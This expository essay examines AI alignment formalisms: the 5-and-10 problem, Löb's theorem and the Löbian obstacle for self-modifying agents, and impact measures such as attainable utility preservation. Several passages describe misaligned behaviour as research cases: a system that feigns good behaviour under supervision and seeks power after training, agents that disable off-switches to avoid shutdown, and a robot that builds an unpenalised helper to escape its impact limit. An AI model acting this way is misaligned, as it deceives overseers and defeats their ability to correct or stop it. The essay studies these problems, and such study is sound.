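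Other arguments start from how people build AI systems. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), argues that systems that plan strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives will have an incentive to seek power because power is useful for those objectives. He grants that people who are actively trying might find it fairly easy to train systems not to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a more specific account of training, in which a system with misaligned goals behaves well as long as it expects supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Its good behaviour earns high reward, which reinforces the misaligned goals, and it seeks power more openly once it detects that training is over.

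Thorstad isn't persuaded by informal arguments of this kind either. He points out that the known cases of learned goals going wrong include simple agents that collected keys instead of opening chests, and that none comes close to the degree of misalignment a catastrophe would require. Evidence about how larger systems behave could settle that dispute, but it wouldn't change the count of permutations. Someone who believed in power-seeking AI mainly because of the theorems should now be less confident, but someone persuaded by Carlsmith's argument need not be.

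## Checking whether a problem exists outside the model

Redescribing the robot at the door showed that its three-in-four chance of avoiding the switch came from the modeller's choice of states. Whole research problems can also come from modelling choices, and it isn't always obvious whether a difficulty exists in the real system or only comes from the definitions. The *invariance test* extends the redescription check to such problems. The modeller holds the real situation fixed, changes something in the formal setup that should make no difference, and sees whether the problem remains. The next step is to look for a person, a program or an institution that meets the problem in practice.

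Before calling a problem unreal, it is worth checking both whether a small change to the model removes it and whether something similar happens in real systems. Suppose a cleaning robot follows the rule "go to the dirtier room". If two rooms are equally dirty, the rule picks neither, and the robot stands in the hall forever. Adding "in a tie, go left" gets the robot moving without changing the house, which suggests that the problem is an artifact of an incomplete rule. But a similar problem does occur in computer circuits that have to decide which of two signals arrived first. When the signals arrive almost together, the circuit can stay undecided for longer than the chip's timing allows. A tie-breaking rule doesn't help there, because the circuit would first have to decide whether there was a tie.

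The 5-and-10 problem and the Löbian obstacle are good test cases from *agent foundations*, the attempt to build a general mathematical theory of agents. People have argued for years about whether either is real. Both depend on a theorem about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, from 1955, applies to formal systems that can express claims about their own proofs. Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is one such system because logicians can encode proofs as numbers. Under the theorem, any such system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P.

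By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway, even though the principle seems reasonable for every P. A discussion of *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research* uses the example of 2 + 2 = 5. Since 2 + 2 = 5 is false, "2 + 2 = 5 has no proof" amounts to "if 2 + 2 = 5 has a proof, then 2 + 2 = 5". If arithmetic could prove this, it could also prove 2 + 2 = 5. A consistent system therefore can't prove that it will never prove something false, which is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

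The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L has a proof, then P is true". Gödel showed how to build such sentences in arithmetic. The starting assumption is that the system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove "L has a proof".
2. L and "L has a proof" together imply P, so P has a proof.
3. By the assumption, P is then true.
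4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if L has a proof, P is true. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. L therefore has a proof, and by step 4, P is true. The system has proved P.

### The 5-and-10 problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent whose only goal is money but which wrongly takes a $5 bill when it could take a $10 bill. The agent is a program that knows its own source code and that of its environment, a second program that pays out whichever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

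Such a proof can exist, even though it seems impossible. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0".

1. Suppose P has a proof. If the agent searches for long enough, it will find this proof, or else another proof with x greater than y.
2. Either way, the agent takes the 5.
3. It then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. In formal logic, "if X, then Y" counts as true whenever X is false, so "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true as well.
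5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if P has a proof, then P is true. They use only the source code of the two programs, so the formal system can carry them out itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
7. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the 5.

Every step of the proof is valid, but the claim that taking the 10 yields 0 is true only because the agent never takes it. The claim that it yields a million would be true for the same reason. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Searching for longer doesn't help the agent, because it becomes more certain to find the proof.

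Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making 10 the default and 5 the action that needs a proof. They then consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and takes whichever bill the first proof supports. This agent takes the 10, because it is easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But if someone rewrites the payout program to pay the same amounts in a convoluted way, a legitimate proof has to work through the new code. A spurious proof bypasses the code and is hardly any longer than before, so the agent finds it first and can end up with the 5.

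Whether the mistake occurs therefore depends on how the program is written. This is only weak evidence against the problem, though, because real environments are hard to predict, and the convoluted program is the more realistic of the two.

### Playing chicken with the universe

A rule called "playing chicken with the universe" blocks the spurious proof. Before the agent looks for proofs about payoffs, it looks for any proof that it will *not* take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately.

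Under this rule, a system that proves only truths can't prove "the agent does not take the 10". If it could, the agent would find the proof and take the 10, making the statement false. Without that proof, the agent can't derive "if I take the 10, I get 0" from the fact that it doesn't take the 10.

*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) credits the rule to Vladimir Nesov and examines why agents need it. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen in advance.) Löb's theorem shows that a proof exists, but the argument also needs the agent to know that it will find that proof before any competing one. Benson-Tilsen therefore studies agents that know their own search order and have a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any statement has a proof. For each action, the agent goes through the possible payoffs in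 a fixed order and records the first one for which "if I take this action, I get this payoff" has a proof. It then takes the action with the best recorded payoff, or the one later on its list if there is a tie.

Benson-Tilsen proved that such an agent's choice depends only on what each action really pays and which payoff the agent tests first for it. Applied to the two bills, with the $10 bill second on the list, his theorem gives these choices:

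| Tested first for the $5 bill | $10 bill: 0 tested first | $10 bill: 5 tested first | $10 bill: 10 tested first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 5 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |
| 10 | takes the 5 | takes the 10 | takes the 10 |

The agent makes the mistake in two of the nine cases, although the bills are the same in all nine. Even the order of the list can change which bill the agent takes. If it tests 0 first for both bills, it takes the $10 bill, but if the $10 bill comes first on the list, it takes the $5 bill.

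Testing the highest possible payoff first for every action avoids all this and has the same effect as playing chicken. If the system could prove that the agent would not take some action, the agent would record the best possible payoff for it. Benson-Tilsen proved that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind when the designer knows only the available actions and the possible payoffs.

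He was still not satisfied with the rule, because an agent that follows it seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule doesn't carry over neatly to agents that reason with probabilities, either. In the probabilistic framework Benson-Tilsen considers, an agent that immediately takes any action it gives probability zero may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

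He treats his theorem as weak evidence that agents who know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge. No physical agent has a halting oracle, so the theorem leaves open whether agents with limited computing power need the rule. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem can remain without this idealization, because an agent that knows far less than everything may still be able to predict its own actions.

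### Is it only a bad choice of "if"?

A *counterfactual* is a claim about what would happen if something false were true. When people ask what they would get if they took the $10 bill, they mean "if" in this counterfactual sense. The agent instead uses the "if" of formal logic, under which every statement of the form "if I take this action, then X" is true when the agent doesn't take the action.

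In *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, an online exchange about a different formalism for choice, one critic argues that this substitution is the whole problem. The critic says theorists adopted the logical "if" so that they could reuse existing proof systems, and that its limits should not be surprising. The critic expects almost any other setup to avoid the problem, and therefore thinks that avoiding it does little to recommend a new theory.

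An easy check is to have the agent calculate what the payout program would give a different program that always takes the 10, rather than what happens if the agent itself takes the 10. That other program really does take the 10, so the "if" condition is always true, and the answer is 10. For a program that always takes the 5, the answer is 5. The problem disappears even though the bills and the payout rule haven't changed.

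Benson-Tilsen notes that his agent could have reasoned in this way. He kept the troublesome "if" because he wanted to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves. For example, suppose two robots running the same program each choose whether to share or grab. If both share, they get $10 each, and if both grab, they get $5 each. If only one grabs, it gets $15 and the other gets nothing. If one robot imagines replacing its own program with "always grab" while the other robot stays as it is, grabbing earns $5 more whatever the other robot does, so it grabs. But the robots run the same program and always choose alike, so both grab and get $5 each instead of $10.

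Replacing the program is therefore harmless when the agent exists in one place and harmful when its surroundings contain copies or good predictors of it. Software is easy to copy, so the second situation isn't exotic. Demski and Garrabrant point out that anyone who considers putting a different agent into a problem has already divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider most of the work.

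Another change is to replace proof with probability. A standard way to evaluate an action is to calculate how much money the agent should expect given that it takes the action. The probability of an outcome B given an action A is P(A and B) divided by P(A). If the agent is certain that it will take the $5 bill, both of these probabilities are zero when A is taking the $10 bill, and zero divided by zero is undefined. In the exchange about linear logic, the developer of the other formalism raised this case. The critic conceded that the problem was broader than they had realised, but still thought it was hard only for systems with a particular weakness.

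Adding a little uncertainty makes the division possible but doesn't make the answer sensible. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Suppose the best action is taking a $10 bill rather than a $5 bill, and repairing the damage costs $8. The agent should expect to end up with $2 if it takes the $10 bill, so it takes the $5 bill. This calculation is correct for the rare cases in which the agent takes the $10 bill, but the damage in those cases has nothing to do with what the bill is worth.

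Learning systems have a more practical solution called *epsilon-exploration*, in which the agent occasionally takes a random action to find out what happens. If similar choices come up often enough, and the agent can't predict when it will explore, it will learn that taking the $10 bill pays 10. Demski and Garrabrant give a counterexample in which an agent applies for a job as a security guard and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer can't predict it, but an agent that stole as a regular policy wouldn't get the job. By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action normally.

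Nobody seems to have met the 5-and-10 problem in practice. People take the $10 bill. They may have a strange thought about the alternative, such as "I'd have to be blind to take the 5", but it does no harm because it still counts against the 5. The closest everyday counterpart is probably a bank that wrongly expects some group of applicants to default, rejects all of them, and so never gets the repayment records that would correct its mistake. Unlike the 5-and-10 agent, which has complete information, the bank lacks data, and it can fix that by making a few loans at random.

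Demski and Garrabrant use the 5-and-10 problem to show that nobody has a good general account of how an agent inside the world should evaluate actions it won't take. They write that they are not worried about intelligent machines getting into trouble by inferring their own actions. The test would count heavily against a prediction that advanced AI systems will pick the smaller pile of money, but they don't make that prediction.

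That claim is harder to dismiss using the invariance test, because proofs, conditional probabilities and program replacement all go wrong, though in different situations. This is some evidence of a real gap in the theory. It is much weaker evidence that the gap matters for safety, since people and existing software choose well enough despite it. The LessWrong wiki's *5-and-10* entry makes the narrower point that whether an algorithm is vulnerable depends on what it is allowed to deduce about itself.

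### The Löbian obstacle

The *Löbian obstacle* concerns an AI system that builds or rewrites its successor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve building very similar agents, so the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose an agent that acts only when it can prove an action is safe wants to build a faster successor that uses the same logic and follows the same rule. The agent can easily prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. To approve the successor, it must also prove that the successor's actions will be safe, which requires the principle that if their logic proves an action is safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the agent can prove this principle for a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance,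 which defeats the purpose of building something faster.

The agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But if each generation has to be weaker than the one before, an agent that starts with ten levels of extra strength has none left after ten rewrites. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, accepts that starting with a very large number of levels helps in a sense, but thinks it treats a symptom. He wanted to know why the best available models of abstract reasoning handle self-reference so badly, and wasn't planning to run such agents.

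The obstacle has counterparts in existing software, because some programs depend on proofs. Several proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, can already prove a proof procedure reliable within their own logic, as noted in the reviews that the funder Open Philanthropy published in 2016. Gödel's theorem still prevents a consistent proof assistant from proving that its whole logic is reliable. Soares wrote that one aim of MIRI's work on the proof assistant HOL was to show that useful self-reference is possible in practice despite this limit.

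The same issue could arise in newer designs. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) proposes self-modifying programs whose changes must carry proofs. She thinks progress in verification and language models has made this approach more attractive. Such a program needn't run into the obstacle if its designers only want to guarantee that every future change will carry a proof, but it would if it had to prove that whatever its successors prove is true.

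Probabilistic reasoners, which don't depend on proofs, don't face the obstacle in its original form. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning, as *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports. For example, arithmetic can't prove that it will never prove 2 + 2 = 5. But a probabilistic reasoner can know that it is nearly certain that 2 + 2 is not 5, and that its probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, so it can work out that it gives 2 + 2 = 5 a very low probability. It can then prove "if I am nearly certain that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5", because the first part is false, without having to believe that 2 + 2 = 5.

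The invariance test gives a clear result here. The agent, the successor and the need for trust all stay the same, but Löb's theorem stops applying when probabilities replace proofs. This doesn't show how a probabilistic agent should trust its successor. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about an early framework for probabilistic self-reference, said that researchers would need a version of the framework that a computer could run and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it before they could call the obstacle resolved.

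Some people expect real AI systems to use heuristics. Soares replies that "Diagonalization isn't specific to logic-based systems". *Diagonalization* here means constructing a case that uses a reasoner's answer to make that answer wrong. For example, a program could ask a forecaster whether the program will print 1, then do the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. Any forecaster that gives a definite answer will be wrong, whether it uses logic, a neural network or any other method. Soares adds that if heuristics approximate a method that wouldn't work, they probably won't work well either.

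Self-reference can cause trouble outside logic. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) describes the procrastination paradox, in which a self-modifying agent puts off an important task forever. Suppose somebody has to press a button eventually, and each day's agent trusts the next day's agent to make sure it happens. Every agent can then leave the job to its successor, and nobody presses the button. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, this can also happen to agents that consult reflective oracles. These are imaginary devices that give probabilities for what other programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. A probabilistic logic developed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano fails in the same situation.

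But the paradox arises only if the future has no last day. If the task has a deadline, the agent on the final day has no successor to rely on and presses the button. The forecaster example shows that some questions defeat every reasoner, but not that "can I trust my successor?" is one of them. Soares agreed with a reviewer that principled probabilistic reasoning probably wouldn't face a similar problem, and noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves. He defended the work mainly as a way to understand reasoning under limited computing power.

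Christiano, in *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, goes further and doubts that trusting a successor requires a special theory. How good it would be to build a particular successor is an ordinary empirical question. A system that shares our values and estimates such things as well as people do would weigh the benefits and risks about as well as we would. People trust themselves because of their track record, not because of an axiom, and they change their minds when they learn something new.

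Part of the disagreement is about how reliable each change has to be. If an AI system makes a billion changes to itself, even a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster each time gives about a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Something close to proof might then be necessary. Christiano thinks tens of changes is more realistic, since ten improvements of 30% already multiply efficiency by more than 13. With ten changes, a one-in-a-thousand risk each time adds up to about 1%. That is still a high risk of catastrophe, but testing and supervision could plausibly reduce it. He also grants that nobody fully understands how the output of a reasoning process comes to count as evidence.

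Demski and colleagues have made some progress on the probabilistic version by sketching proofs that agents following certain forms of updateless decision theory would not strictly prefer to modify themselves. In the most relevant result, the agent doesn't know which actions it will take later, only that its usual decision rule will choose them. This is closer to the situation of a system that can't predict every action of a smarter successor.

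The result depends on strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They also say a realistic theorem would have to account for the agent's limited computing power. Until someone proves such a theorem, the invariance test can separate the problem of trusting a successor from Löb's theorem, but can't settle how hard the problem is for a real system.

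## Reading the record of patches

When theorists find a bad result in a formalism, they usually change the formalism. A *patch* is a change that removes one particular bad result. For example, the rule of playing chicken with the universe keeps the 5-and-10 agent from finding spurious proofs. Scientists also patch successful theories, so a long series of patches, which critics often take as a sign that a formalism is failing, is weaker evidence than what each patch achieved.

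The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good patches from bad ones. He thought scientists work in *research programmes*, each with a hard core of basic ideas that its members won't give up and a protective belt of less fundamental ideas that they use to apply the core to particular phenomena. Peter Godfrey-Smith's lecture notes, *WITT 2020 slides 14 Frameworks* (2020), list two of Lakatos's rules. Scientists should change only the protective belt, and their changes should be *progressive*, meaning that the programme comes to apply more widely or more precisely. Lakatos also had a stricter version, in which each change must predict some new fact and observations must confirm at least some of these predictions. A programme whose changes only absorb the last counterexample is *degenerating*.

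Two patches to Newton's theory illustrate the difference. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving quite as the theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws, assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it should be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both patches protected Newton's theory from an awkward observation, and both predicted something new, but only one prediction came true. If Le Verrier had responded to the failed searches by saying that Vulcan was too dark to see, that patch would have predicted nothing.

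Most alignment formalisms don't predict observations this directly. The nearest equivalent is often a case that a patch handles even though nobody designed the patch for it. This is weaker evidence than finding a planet, because the new case may share the idealizations of the old ones. With that caveat, anyone can apply Lakatos's distinction to a formalism by listing its changes in date order and answering three questions about each:

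1. Did an observation prompt the change, or a counterexample inside the formalism?
2. What else did the change explain, leaving out the case it was made for?
3. What new failure did it cause?

### Reward minus impact

Impact measures suit this procedure because their history is short and their designers documented most of the failures. Someone who tells a robot to cross a room probably won't think to mention the vase in the way. If the robot breaks the vase when it could have gone around it, the damage is a *side effect*. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, described a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact that the agent doesn't need for its objective. An *impact measure* penalises an agent for changing the world too much, so that designers don't have to list everything it should leave alone.

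Most proposals have the general form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, set out:

total reward = r − β × d(s, s′)

Here r is the task reward, s is the current state of the world, and s′ is a *baseline*, which represents the world without the agent's interference. The *deviation measure* d gives the size of the difference between s and s′, and the designer chooses the weight β.

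Suppose that breaking a vase and breaking some eggs each count as a deviation of 0.5, and the weight is 10. The penalty for either is then 5 points. If walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, the robot goes around it. If making an omelette earns 50 points, the robot breaks the eggs. It makes both choices even though the designer hasn't told it anything about vases or eggs.

### Choosing a baseline

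The obvious baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. It works when only the agent changes the world. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a *gridworld*, a small simulated world made of squares, where a robot has to cross a restaurant while a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the robot incurs a penalty for a change it didn't cause. With two of the three deviation measures they tried, the robot took the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty, a behavior they call *interference*.

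The remaining measure passed the test only because its penalty had no effect on the robot's choice. The penalty depends entirely on whether the agent can get back to the starting state. In this gridworld the robot can't do that whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. Krakovna told AXRP that this was an artifact of the environment.

Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein had suggested another baseline in 2017, the world if nobody had switched the agent on. Later researchers used a similar one, the *inaction* baseline, in which the agent is present but always does nothing. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

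The inaction baseline causes a different problem, called *offsetting*. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and a robot earns 50 points for rescuing it. In the baseline the vase breaks, so the robot incurs a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. Its best plan is to rescue the vase, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt. In an AXRP interview with the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, host Daniel Filan gave the grimmer example of an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

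*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) prevented offsetting with the *stepwise inaction* baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The robot is penalized once, when it rescues the vase. After that, the vase is already safe in the baseline, so the robot incurs no penalty for leaving it alone.

However, comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a step later. By the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers therefore added *rollouts*, in which the agent simulates taking the action and then doing nothing for a while, and compares the result with a simulation of doing nothing throughout.

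Rollouts in turn go wrong when an agent opens a door on its way to the shops and the wind can blow a vase over. The agent incurs a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the simulation assumes that it will never close it. Closing the door would save the vase, but this counts as a change from the new baseline and can incur a second penalty, so the agent leaves the door open, even though the owner wants it to offset the effect of opening it. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that an agent in such a simulation can jump but can't prepare to land.

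Doing nothing isn't always safe, either. If the agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash. Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent would then incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and others suggested going back to the inaction baseline and allowing offsetting. They proposed rewarding every state in which the task is complete, to stop the agent from undoing it. Lindner and colleagues objected that this reward is so high that the agent might ignore harmful side effects of the finished task, and that many tasks have no clear point of completion. They added that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a new reason to avoid being switched off. They concluded that offsetting was still an unsolved problem.

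### Measuring the deviation

Designers also had to decide how to measure a change. The simplest deviation measure, *unreachability*, is 0 if the agent can easily get back to the baseline and 1 if it can't get back at all. In one gridworld, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it where it can still be moved. Neither choice lets the agent restore the original arrangement, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both therefore get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter path and pushes the box into the corner.

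Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with *relative reachability*, which looks at every state x that the agent might want to reach:

d(s, s′) = average over all x of max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

R(s, x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x, 0 if it can't, and something in between if getting there takes time. The measure is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline. Pushing the box into a corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, so it now gets a larger penalty than the careful path.

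Krakovna and colleagues also wanted a measure that could distinguish one broken vase from a hundred. Suppose a robot can break vases but not mend them, and the model has a state for each combination of broken and intact vases. Breaking one vase puts half of the states out of reach, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking ten gives about 0.999. The measure can now easily distinguish one broken vase from a hundred, but not ten from a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, which would help but would also bring human preferences into the measure.

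*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of *auxiliary* reward functions, extra goals that the agent doesn't pursue but should remain able to pursue:

d(s, s′) = average over auxiliary rewards of |V(s′) − V(s)|

V(s) is the most that the agent could earn under that reward function starting from s. Relative reachability is roughly the special case with one auxiliary goal for each state. The vertical bars mean that gains in ability count as well as losses. If only losses counted, an agent would incur no penalty for disabling its off-switch. An agent that has been shut down can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch increases the agent's abilities compared with doing nothing.

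The off-switch example also shows how much the penalty depends on rollouts. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent is on, with a discount factor of 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it immediately makes 250 points attainable. Waiting one step leaves 249 attainable, because the agent can still disable the switch afterward. Looking one step ahead therefore gives a penalty of 1, whereas comparing disablement with an actual shutdown gives 250.

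Turner and colleagues compared AUP with several weakened versions of it in five gridworlds, and only the full version passed all five tests. They also found, unexpectedly, that the auxiliary goals could be random. Five random goals were enough to protect the box, far fewer than one might expect.

The penalty weight remains hard to set. In these gridworlds, reaching the goal earns the agent 1 point and ends the episode, after which the agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing equals the weight. Finishing is worth 0.33 points at the default weight of 0.67, and the agent never finishes if the weight is above 1. Designers might start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a single step down can take an agent from doing nothing to doing something unsafe.

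The shutdown results also depend on the modeller's choices. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch if only losses counted and left it alone if gains counted too. But they report that this pattern didn't hold in another gridworld, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. A real owner would describe both kinds of interruption as switching the robot off.

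### A robot that builds another robot

Armstrong found a more general problem in early 2020. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows that an agent can escape a limit on its own abilities by building a second agent, or *subagent*.

The numbers here are illustrative. A robot stands eight steps from a red button, which represents some power its designers don't want it to gain. The only auxiliary goal is to get the button pressed, which is worth 1 point, multiplied by 0.9 for each step the robot must take to reach it. The robot's attainable utility therefore starts at 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, and rises to 0.81 if it walks to within two steps of the button. The penalties along the way add up to 0.38.

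Suppose the robot instead builds a helper from parts lying next to it. It programs the helper to stay out of the way if the robot ever heads for the red button, and otherwise to do whatever earns the robot's task reward. Attainable utility is what the robot could get if it headed for the button, and the helper would make no difference then, so the figure is still 0.43 and building the helper incurs no penalty. The robot then stands still, which never incurs a penalty under the stepwise baseline. The helper has no penalty of its own, so it can go anywhere.

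Rollouts can narrow this loophole. If the simulations assume that the robot does nothing, and the robot really does nothing, the helper can't behave well in the simulation and differently in reality. Armstrong showed that the measure then works much like one with the inaction baseline, which a helper can still partly defeat. The helper can stand beside the button, as long as the robot can't order it to press. This doesn't change the robot's own attainable utility, so the measure goes from limiting what the robot could do to limiting, more weakly, what the two robots actually do. The penalty for losing abilities works better. If the robot gives the helper its only pair of legs, the robot is penalized because its attainable utility can fall from 0.43 to 0.

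The penalty depends on what the agent could do in the future, so even without a second robot, the agent can reduce it by restricting its own future actions. For example, a robot that locks its wheels so that it can't turn could drive straight past the red button without gaining the ability to press it.

Armstrong compared three impact measures, including "twenty billion questions" from his earlier work with Levinstein, which measures how far a very long list of facts about the world differs from what it would have been without the agent.

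| Measure | Can the agent build a helper without a penalty? | Does it gain by doing so? |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty billion questions | Yes | Generally no |
| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes with the stepwise baseline, no with the inaction baseline |
| Attainable utility | Probably | Yes |

Twenty billion questions does well because it measures changes to the world regardless of who caused them. One reader suspected that the stepwise baseline caused the problem, and expected attainable utility to be safe with the inaction baseline. Armstrong's fuller analysis only partly supports this, because the helper still gets around the limit on gaining power with that baseline. He thought the results undermined attainable utility more than relative reachability, because attainable utility was meant to limit the agent's power.

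This problem clearly exists outside the model, since people who aren't allowed to do something themselves often hire someone else to do it. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, a commenter asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age and many other things, and the commenter doubted that a simple formula could replace the complicated rules people use. Turner replied that responsibility was a red herring and that simple measures were already working in complex environments.

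### The table of patches

| Year | Change | Problem it addressed | What else it explained | New problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Inaction baseline | Interference | Clocks, weather and other background changes | Offsetting |
| 2018 | Relative reachability | All irreversible acts cost the same | Partial losses, such as a box stuck against a wall | Avoiding shutdown costs nothing |
| 2019 | Attainable utility, counting gains and losses | Avoiding shutdown costs nothing | Includes relative reachability as a special case, and works with random goals | Penalises useful gains in ability |
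| 2019 | Stepwise inaction baseline | Offsetting | People's reactions to what the agent does | Misses delayed effects, and makes subagents more useful |
| 2019 | Rollouts | Delayed effects | Little | The agent leaves the door open |
| 2020 | Inaction baseline again, with a reward for finished tasks | The agent leaves the door open | A formal definition of interference | A new reason to avoid shutdown |

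On a harsh reading, this is a degenerating research programme. Every problem in the table came from a thought experiment or a toy environment, not from observing a deployed system. Most of the fixes were narrow, and in tests of AUP each patch solved only one problem in the set, the one it was made for. When Turner and colleagues put the inaction baseline back, AUP failed only the offsetting test. When they counted only losses, or left out rollouts, it failed only the shutdown test. Researchers also dropped the inaction baseline in 2019 to prevent offsetting, then returned to it in 2020 to allow offsetting.

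Rohin Shah gave a reason to expect this to continue. In an online discussion of the first version of AUP, he argued that an impact measure probably can't be safe, useful and independent of human values all at once. It is easy to get two of the three. For example, a penalty so large that the agent never does anything is safe and requires no knowledge of human values, but it makes the agent useless. On AXRP, Krakovna credited Shah with this point and said she pretty much agreed.

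An example from Lindner and colleagues shows why the argument is plausible. An AI system runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. It can use a process that releases a lot of harmless oxygen or one that releases a small amount of poison, and it chooses the poison because it has less mass. Raising the penalty's weight shuts the plant down, and lowering it still leaves a risk of poisoning people. The measure of waste needs to reflect that people care more about poison than oxygen.

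Turner answered that it was far too early to conclude that no impact measure could work. One person had worked on the first formulation for two months, similar predictions of impossibility had been wrong before, and it is hard to tell "this can't be done" from "I don't yet see how to do it". Shah agreed that he had no proof, but he still thought the argument was strong enough that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain why it doesn't apply to theirs. That standard seems fair to both sides, because it leaves room for future patches while preventing designers from treating each new counterexample as an isolated bug.

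The table can also be read more favourably. Attainable utility was more general than the measure it replaced, and nobody had expected random goals to succeed. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal explanation for their success. He wrote the paper containing the power-seeking theorems partly to find one. Whatever those theorems fail to establish about real systems, a patch to an impact measure had led to a new question about agents in general.

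### What happened after 2020

The most direct test of Turner's optimism came in 2020, when Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of much larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. They gave the agent a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network had derived from the agent's observations without any information about what people wanted. Turner said on AXRP that one such goal was enough for good performance. The agent could still do its tasks, and sometimes earned more task reward than an agent without an impact penalty. This is the best evidence in the record that the programme was progressive, because the method worked in environments far more complicated than those used to develop it. But SafeLife is still a simulation, and the result doesn't bear on subagents or on agents capable of seeking power in the real world.

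Turner became less hopeful about the larger ambition. He told AXRP that even if researchers found a good way to limit impact, competing companies would be tempted to raise the limit a little at a time, and some would raise it too far. He also thought impact measures did nothing to ensure that a trained system would pursue the goal its designers had specified. In a separate online exchange, he said he hoped that stopping an AI system from seizing power wouldn't require much knowledge of human values, but he thought that avoiding ordinary side effects completely would. For example, a designer has to tell a vehicle whether people would rather it hit pigeons or cats. On ordinary side effects, he was conceding a good part of Shah's argument.

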